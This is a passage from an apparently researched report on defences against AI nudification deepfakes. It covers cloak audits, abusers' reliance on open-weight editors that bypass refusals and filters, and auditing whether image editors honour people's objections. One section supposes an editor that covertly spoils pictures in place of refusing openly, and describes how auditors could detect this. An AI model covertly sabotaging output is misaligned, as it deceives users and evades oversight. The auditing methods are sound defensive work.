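Most cloaking tests use edits such as new backgrounds or added objects. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) ran the first audit of four cloaks against nudification. They used 648 pictures of invented, clothed adults and an older Stable Diffusion model that redraws a selected region of a photo. Software then scored each result from 0 to 1 for nudity and exposed skin, where 1 means it found neither.

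Unprotected pictures scored 0.49, since the model often failed even without interference. PhotoGuard scored 0.33 and another cloak, DiffusionGuard, scored 0.42, so both did worse than no protection. Only AdvPaint clearly worked, scoring 0.95, but only when its program was given in advance the exact region someone would later redraw. As that region grew, the score fell to 0.74, then 0.46, then 0.28. A picture's owner can't know the region beforehand, and editing software commonly widens it by default to hide the seams.

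The audit may be slightly too harsh, because PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint all cut a face-recognition score from about 0.6 to 0.1, which made the person in the fake harder to identify. Qiwei and colleagues don't count this as enough, and they are surely right in the case of an office bully, who can put the colleague's name under the picture.

The audit also casts doubt on some earlier claims of success. Developers of these cloaks had often measured how much the pixels of an edit changed, but two such measures barely correlated with whether the result was a nude (−0.16 and −0.18). Grebe and colleagues avoided this mistake by asking judges whether each edit had worked. But nobody has yet tested VETO or DiE-VL in the nudification audit, and Qiwei and colleagues don't rule out that a better cloak could pass it.

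### Editors that ignore every mark

Refusals, harm checks, permission lookups and the filter that MIRAGE relies on no longer apply when someone runs an open-weight editor on their own computer. A developer can train the model itself to respond to a mark, as GuardDoor does, but the user can choose a model without that training, including an older copy of the same one.

People who make sexual deepfakes already work this way. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 such images and videos from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. An automated detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. The board attracts people with technical skills, so these shares probably overstate the role of open models in abuse as a whole. Even so, they show that people keep using older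 models after safer ones come out.

Developers can't recall older models that they have already released. Cui and colleagues write that after a public release "no single entity can prevent or monitor downstream misuse". They also traced sexual add-on models that users shared, nearly all through one archive. About 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

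A cloak can still work here because it is part of the photo itself. With changes of up to 12 steps, the joint VETO cloak for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit reduced the success rates of edits to 1.7% and 7.7% respectively. *MIRAGE* also combined its own pattern with PhotoGuard's. Hosted services then refused the photo and one local editor spoiled it, but the paper shows this in only a few examples.

None of these cloaking tests used a video model, though about a third of the material Cui and colleagues collected was video. People often train add-ons for celebrities on many photos, so cloaking one new portrait makes little difference. Private people, who made up 55.8% of the targets, might gain more because an abuser may have only one photo of them.

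### Who gives up when abuse gets harder

Defenders of imperfect protection reply that it only has to make abuse more trouble than it is worth, as Salman and colleagues argued for PhotoGuard. Its success then depends on how much trouble a particular abuser is willing to take.

The protection works best against casual users of popular apps. Someone who types a cruel request into a hosted editor on impulse may well give up if it is refused, particularly if the alternative is to install and learn unfamiliar software. Grok's output of revealing pictures fell sharply around the time of X's curbs in January, even though they had significant gaps.

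*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence that many would-be abusers can't make sexual deepfakes alone. The researchers analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about sexual deepfakes between June and November 2025. Users asked others to make a picture 17,702 times, and only 62 of those requests got a response. The software analysed only the text, not the pictures, so it may have missed some responses, but most requesters apparently got nothing.

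People who want to get round the protection are better served elsewhere. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, people post requests and skilled members take them on. One member made 780 items. A requester only has to supply a photo and wait, so a technical obstacle hardly affects them. The skilled member has to overcome it once and can then reuse the solution for everyone.

Commercial nudification services spread the effort across many customers in the same way. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 of these services on Reddit, where users tend to have less technical skill than on 4chan, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents a picture. If cloaked photos became common, these businesses would have good reason to learn to remove the cloaking.

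Some casual users also become skilled. Among the named 4chan users in the study, 71 began to post their own deepfakes after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with people who teach newcomers. This doesn't prove the teaching led them to post, because keen learners would seek out teachers anyway. Discussion of tools on 4chan rose briefly about two months after a large model-sharing site removed models of real people. Some abusers may have moved instead of stopping, though one short rise is weak evidence.

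The share of abusers a protection stops can be quite different from the share of pictures it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 casual abusers would make two pictures each and 50 skilled ones would make 50 each. Stopping every casual abuser would stop 95% of the people but only 43% of the pictures. For the colleague, the share of people stopped may matter more, since the person most likely to target her is somebody she knows, and few offices have anyone with the skill to get round the protection.

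Protection also takes the owner time and computing power for every photo. DiE-VL takes almost ten minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor, which is quicker than MIRAGE but much slower than VETO. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a design that needs less computing power because it adds one ready-made pattern to any photo. The pattern survived clean-up better than similar reusable ones, but the tests used older Stable Diffusion editors. With any method, the photographer has to choose a pattern now, and an abuser can save the portrait and wait for better tools.

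The argument that cloaking deters misuse by making it take more effort is weakest for a stalker or a vengeful former partner, who has one target, strong motivation and perhaps hundreds of unprotected photos. A photographer who offers the colleague a cloaked portrait should tell her that it may not stop someone like this, or she may publish pictures that she would otherwise have kept private.

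## How outsiders could check what a model does

None of the tests described so far shows whether an image editor would decline to make a friendly, clothed picture because the person in it objects. An outsider, such as a regulator, could test this without the company's help by submitting the colleague's portrait and the leaving-card request twice, once with an objection and once without. If the editor makes both pictures, the objection made no difference. If it refuses both, something else probably caused the refusals.

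### Pairs that differ in one thing

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Printed notice | "No AI edits" across the portrait | "Annual Conference" in the same place and size |
| Requester's remark | "She hates having her picture taken" | "She loves having her picture taken" |
| Permission record | Granted for private cards | Granted, then withdrawn the day before |
| Origin, with no permission on file | Record of a camera photo | Record of an AI-generated portrait |
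| Invisible mark | Protection mark | Random noise of the same strength |

An editor that honours the signal should respond differently to the two versions in every row except the one on origin, where it should respond the same way. The neutral text and the random noise are controls, because an editor that refuses every portrait with writing on it isn't responding to the objection itself.

Everything else has to match, which is hard to achieve. In Ren's tests, one file name contained "ai_generated", which Claude mentioned in its answer. The record for the AI-generated portrait also gave a creation date later than the licence's start date, and one system detected the discrepancy. Ren otherwise kept conditions steady by opening a new conversation for every run, turning off memory, and following a randomly ordered list. An auditor should also run both halves of a pair close together in time,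 because the company might update a filter during the test.

Ren supplied the records as text in the prompt. An audit of an editor should also attach them to the image file, as a photographer would. If the editor acts on the records in the prompt but not on those in the file, the company needs to fix how the editor reads files.

An audit should also cover each route the public uses to reach a model, because a company can filter its developer interface and its public website differently. Hoag and colleagues tested commercial models through developer interfaces, while Ren used public websites. People should write the test requests, since Hoag and colleagues warn that their machine-written prompts may have triggered more refusals.

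### Scoring both kinds of mistake

The audit needs two rates:

- false allow rate = requests allowed without permission ÷ all requests without permission
- false block rate = requests stopped despite permission ÷ all requests with permission

Ren's rates were 13 of 689 (1.9%) and 2 of 174 (1.1%) across all the tests with a stated rule. Neither rate means much alone, because an editor that refuses everything never makes a false allow. When permission was valid, the auditor should report requests for verification separately from refusals, since a question inconveniences the office worker less than a refusal does.

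The portrait with no mark, record or remark doesn't belong in either rate, because people disagree about the right response. The auditor should publish what the editor did and let readers decide which responses were failures.

The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI uses to compare versions of its image model, suits these pairs. It excludes pairs with the same answer and checks whether the rest lean one way more than coin tosses would. If the editor refused only the marked portrait in 12 pairs and only the unmarked one in 3, that would be fair evidence that the mark matters, because fifteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 3.5% of the time. With only five differing pairs, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold even if all five leaned the same way. OpenAI's apparent drop from four forbidden sexual pictures to one involved at most five prompts whose results changed, so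 it could not have been statistically significant.

The auditor should also choose the main comparison in advance, as Ren did. OpenAI compared two new models with the old one on three outcomes, overall and in nine categories, and didn't adjust for making 60 comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, up to about three could be expected to look significant by chance.

### How many clean results are enough

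Suppose an editor makes no false allows in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For the 540 clean runs in Ren's study, the limit would be about 0.56%. An auditor needs about 3,000 clean trials to get it down to 0.1%. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 trials in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

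OpenAI's tools make 3 billion images a week. If a readable objection should stop one in a thousand of them, even a 0.1% failure rate would mean 3,000 unwanted pictures a week.

Ren's 540 runs also cover five systems. Only 84 were ChatGPT's, and 84 clean trials give a limit of about 3.5%.

The larger problem is that the runs weren't independent, because they all used one face. Perhaps the systems handled that face and those records easily, in which case they would go on succeeding for the same reason. (Asking one person a question 540 times isn't a survey of 540 people.)

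Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*m* is the number of runs per person, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same person are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more similar than results for different people, and 1 means they are identical. The table shows how much evidence 3,000 clean runs would provide if ρ were 0.1, an invented value.

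| People | Runs each | Effective trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 30 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10 | 26% |

With the same ρ, 540 runs on one face also give a limit of about 26%, so another 2,460 runs on that face would barely change the limit.

An auditor can't estimate ρ from a test that finds no failures. A cautious auditor can instead count each person, rather than each run, as one trial. If 59 randomly chosen people go through the whole test without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would fail for at most 5% of the population they were drawn from. The same reasoning applies to marks and wordings, so testing twenty kinds of notice gives more evidence than testing one notice twenty times.

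### Catching an edit that the system spoiled on purpose

Outsiders can easily count refusals, but a spoiled edit is hard to tell from an ordinary failure, which even good editing models produce. FLUX.2 failed on 19% of unprotected tasks in the VETO tests, so one smeared face doesn't prove that a model was responding to an objection.

The auditor has to compare quality on matched images:

1. Upload each portrait with and without the objection, several times each, with the same instruction.
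2. Mix up the results and give them to judges who don't know which is which.
3. Have the judges score whether each picture follows the instruction, keeps the person recognizable and is free of obvious flaws.
4. For each portrait, subtract the average score with the objection from the average score without it.

Because each portrait is compared with itself, a dark photo or an awkward pose shouldn't bias the result. If the differences have a standard deviation *s* and the true average drop is *d*, an auditor needs roughly 7.84s²/d² portraits for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance threshold. On a ten-point scale with s = 2, detecting a half-point drop takes about 125 portraits. If the editor makes one edit in 50 worse by five points, the average drop is only 0.1, and detecting it takes about 3,100. The auditor should therefore also compare how many pictures are very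 bad.

A drop in quality shows that the signal has an effect, but not that anyone intended that effect. A cloak can ruin an edit even if the company doesn't know the cloak is there.

An objection stored outside the pixels makes a much cleaner test, because the image model gets the same pixels with or without it. The auditor can attach a "notAllowed" record to one copy of the portrait and a harmless record to the other. If faces smear only when the objection is attached, some part of the system has almost certainly read the record and changed the result.

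Invisible marks are harder to interpret. If the editor is an open-weight model, the auditor can run the same model locally and compare the results. If the local copy produces a good picture and the hosted one produces a smeared picture, the hosted service is probably causing the smearing. If both pictures are smeared, the cause could be a cloak on the photo or the model's training, and the auditor may need the developer's training records to find out which.

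Judging errors make rare sabotage especially hard to detect. Suppose an editor acts on an objection in 1% of the requests that contain one. If it refuses openly, and never refuses otherwise, a tester who sends 300 such requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Now suppose it spoils the picture instead, and the judges catch 95% of spoiled pictures but also flag 5% of ordinary ones. They would flag 5.9% of pictures with the objection and 5.0% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a simple comparison, the tester would need about 10,000 pictures with the objection and 10,000 without it.

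Complaints won't help much either, because users may just blame the editor.

### Whose photos to use

Ren avoided most ethical problems by being the only test subject and keeping the photos private. A larger audit would need hundreds of volunteers. They should agree to the particular edits, to what the auditor may publish, and to each company's terms for keeping uploads or training on them.

The test records can still contain refusals. These refusals are fictional, and the volunteer has actually agreed to the pictures they forbid, so the model shouldn't wrong anybody if it makes one by mistake.

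Invented people need no consent, but they are poorly suited to a consent audit. If a system made the picture despite an objection, the auditor couldn't tell whether it ignored the objection or correctly detected that the person was invented. Volunteers are better for testing friendly pictures, and invented adults are better for testing most humiliating ones.

### Legal risk in testing for sexual images

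An auditor who tests the leaving card with willing volunteers should face little legal risk. Testing for sexual images is much riskier, and it is mostly illegal when it involves children.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains what different groups are allowed to do with child sexual abuse material, mainly under American law. Developers generally can't access it, though they can use hashes to detect known images. Reporting hotlines can hold it and train detectors on it, but they can't generate it to test a model. Only law enforcement can generate it for testing, and it may lack the money or expertise to do so.

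Developers therefore either avoid such tests or use harmless "proxy concepts". Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blonde people and people in glasses. The models could then draw blonde people in glasses without having seen any. This suggests that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine those too. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes a similar result, in which a model could still draw a child in glasses after researchers filtered out about 94% of the training images of children.

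Proxies are useful for studying what a model can draw, but they are a poor test of a hosted service because a nudity filter is not designed to react to glasses.

American federal law did not protect companies or researchers who ran the real test when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Kale and colleagues still described generating such images as illegal in 2026. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing, but its exemption gives no protection from federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour. If Congress does not, the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it excluded good-faith security research from hacking charges in 2022.

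Abusers might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would keep out impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers.

In November 2025, the UK Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested models for child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Public safety organisations had the same problem, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

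Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, lets the government create a defence for testers it has authorised. The defence can cover offences including making indecent images of children and creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult. The government can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

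The Act protects a tester only if regulations have created the defence and the tester has an authorisation, so a university researcher who simply starts testing is still at risk. The list of offences also omits the new offences of making or supplying a nudification tool, although the government can add to it. This could matter to someone testing how easily an open-weight editor can be turned into such a tool.

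According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, Ofcom has its own defence to the new offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images, so the regulator is in a better position on at least that offence.

Kale and colleagues recommend that governments let vetted institutions run such tests in secure conditions. An outside auditor could then design the test, while the institution kept the pictures and returned only the scores. This would be slow, though. Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, already depends on authorised partners to check its detection software, and it told Mithani that waiting for their feedback delays its work.

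### What only the company can supply

An outside audit measures how often the editor fails on the auditor's requests. It can't measure how many people are affected, because it can't show how often real users make such requests.

OpenAI says that it has studied how harms arise in production and that it monitors its image tools live and afterwards, so it presumably has much of this information. But its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 includes no production rates, data on appeals or logs of blocked requests. Kale and colleagues find that developers typically describe their safeguards only in general terms.

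The most useful figures would be how many uploads carried a readable objection and how often the system responded in each way. An auditor could check a random sample of 3,000 of these uploads. Most would show different people, which would reduce the problem of repeated runs on one face.

To measure false blocks, the auditor needs a random sample of blocked requests and a record of which filter stopped each one. Appeals are weaker evidence, because most users who are wrongly refused probably give up. Complaints from people shown in the pictures need a separate count, and they will be rare as long as those people don't find out about the pictures.

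Even with complete logs, the company doesn't know whether the colleague would have minded the beach picture, so it can't calculate a false allow rate for photos with no sign that someone objects. It could ask a sample of the people shown, but it would first have to identify them.

The company also has to disclose when it changes the model, a filter or a policy. Hoag and colleagues present the results of their March 2026 tests as a snapshot. If a later audit finds fewer refusals, an outsider can't tell whether the company loosened a rule or the new requests were easier. Running the old and new versions on the same requests would show which, but usually only the company still has the old version. A company that reports a drop in violations should also give the starting number of violations, which X left out when it reported that Grok's had halved.

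Regulators can demand some of this information and gather some through their own tests, as in Ofcom's audit of Grok on X. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lets the government require internet services to verify that people in pornography consent to its publication, and to deal with withdrawn consent. A regulator could then require records from those services. But these powers concern published pornography, so they wouldn't cover an image editor that makes a beach picture for one user.

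Logs contain many private photos, so the company has a good reason not to hand them over. Instead, the auditor could write the program that counts the outcomes, and the company could run it on its own servers. The auditor could check that the company ran it honestly by looking for the paired requests from the outside audit, whose outcomes the auditor already knows.
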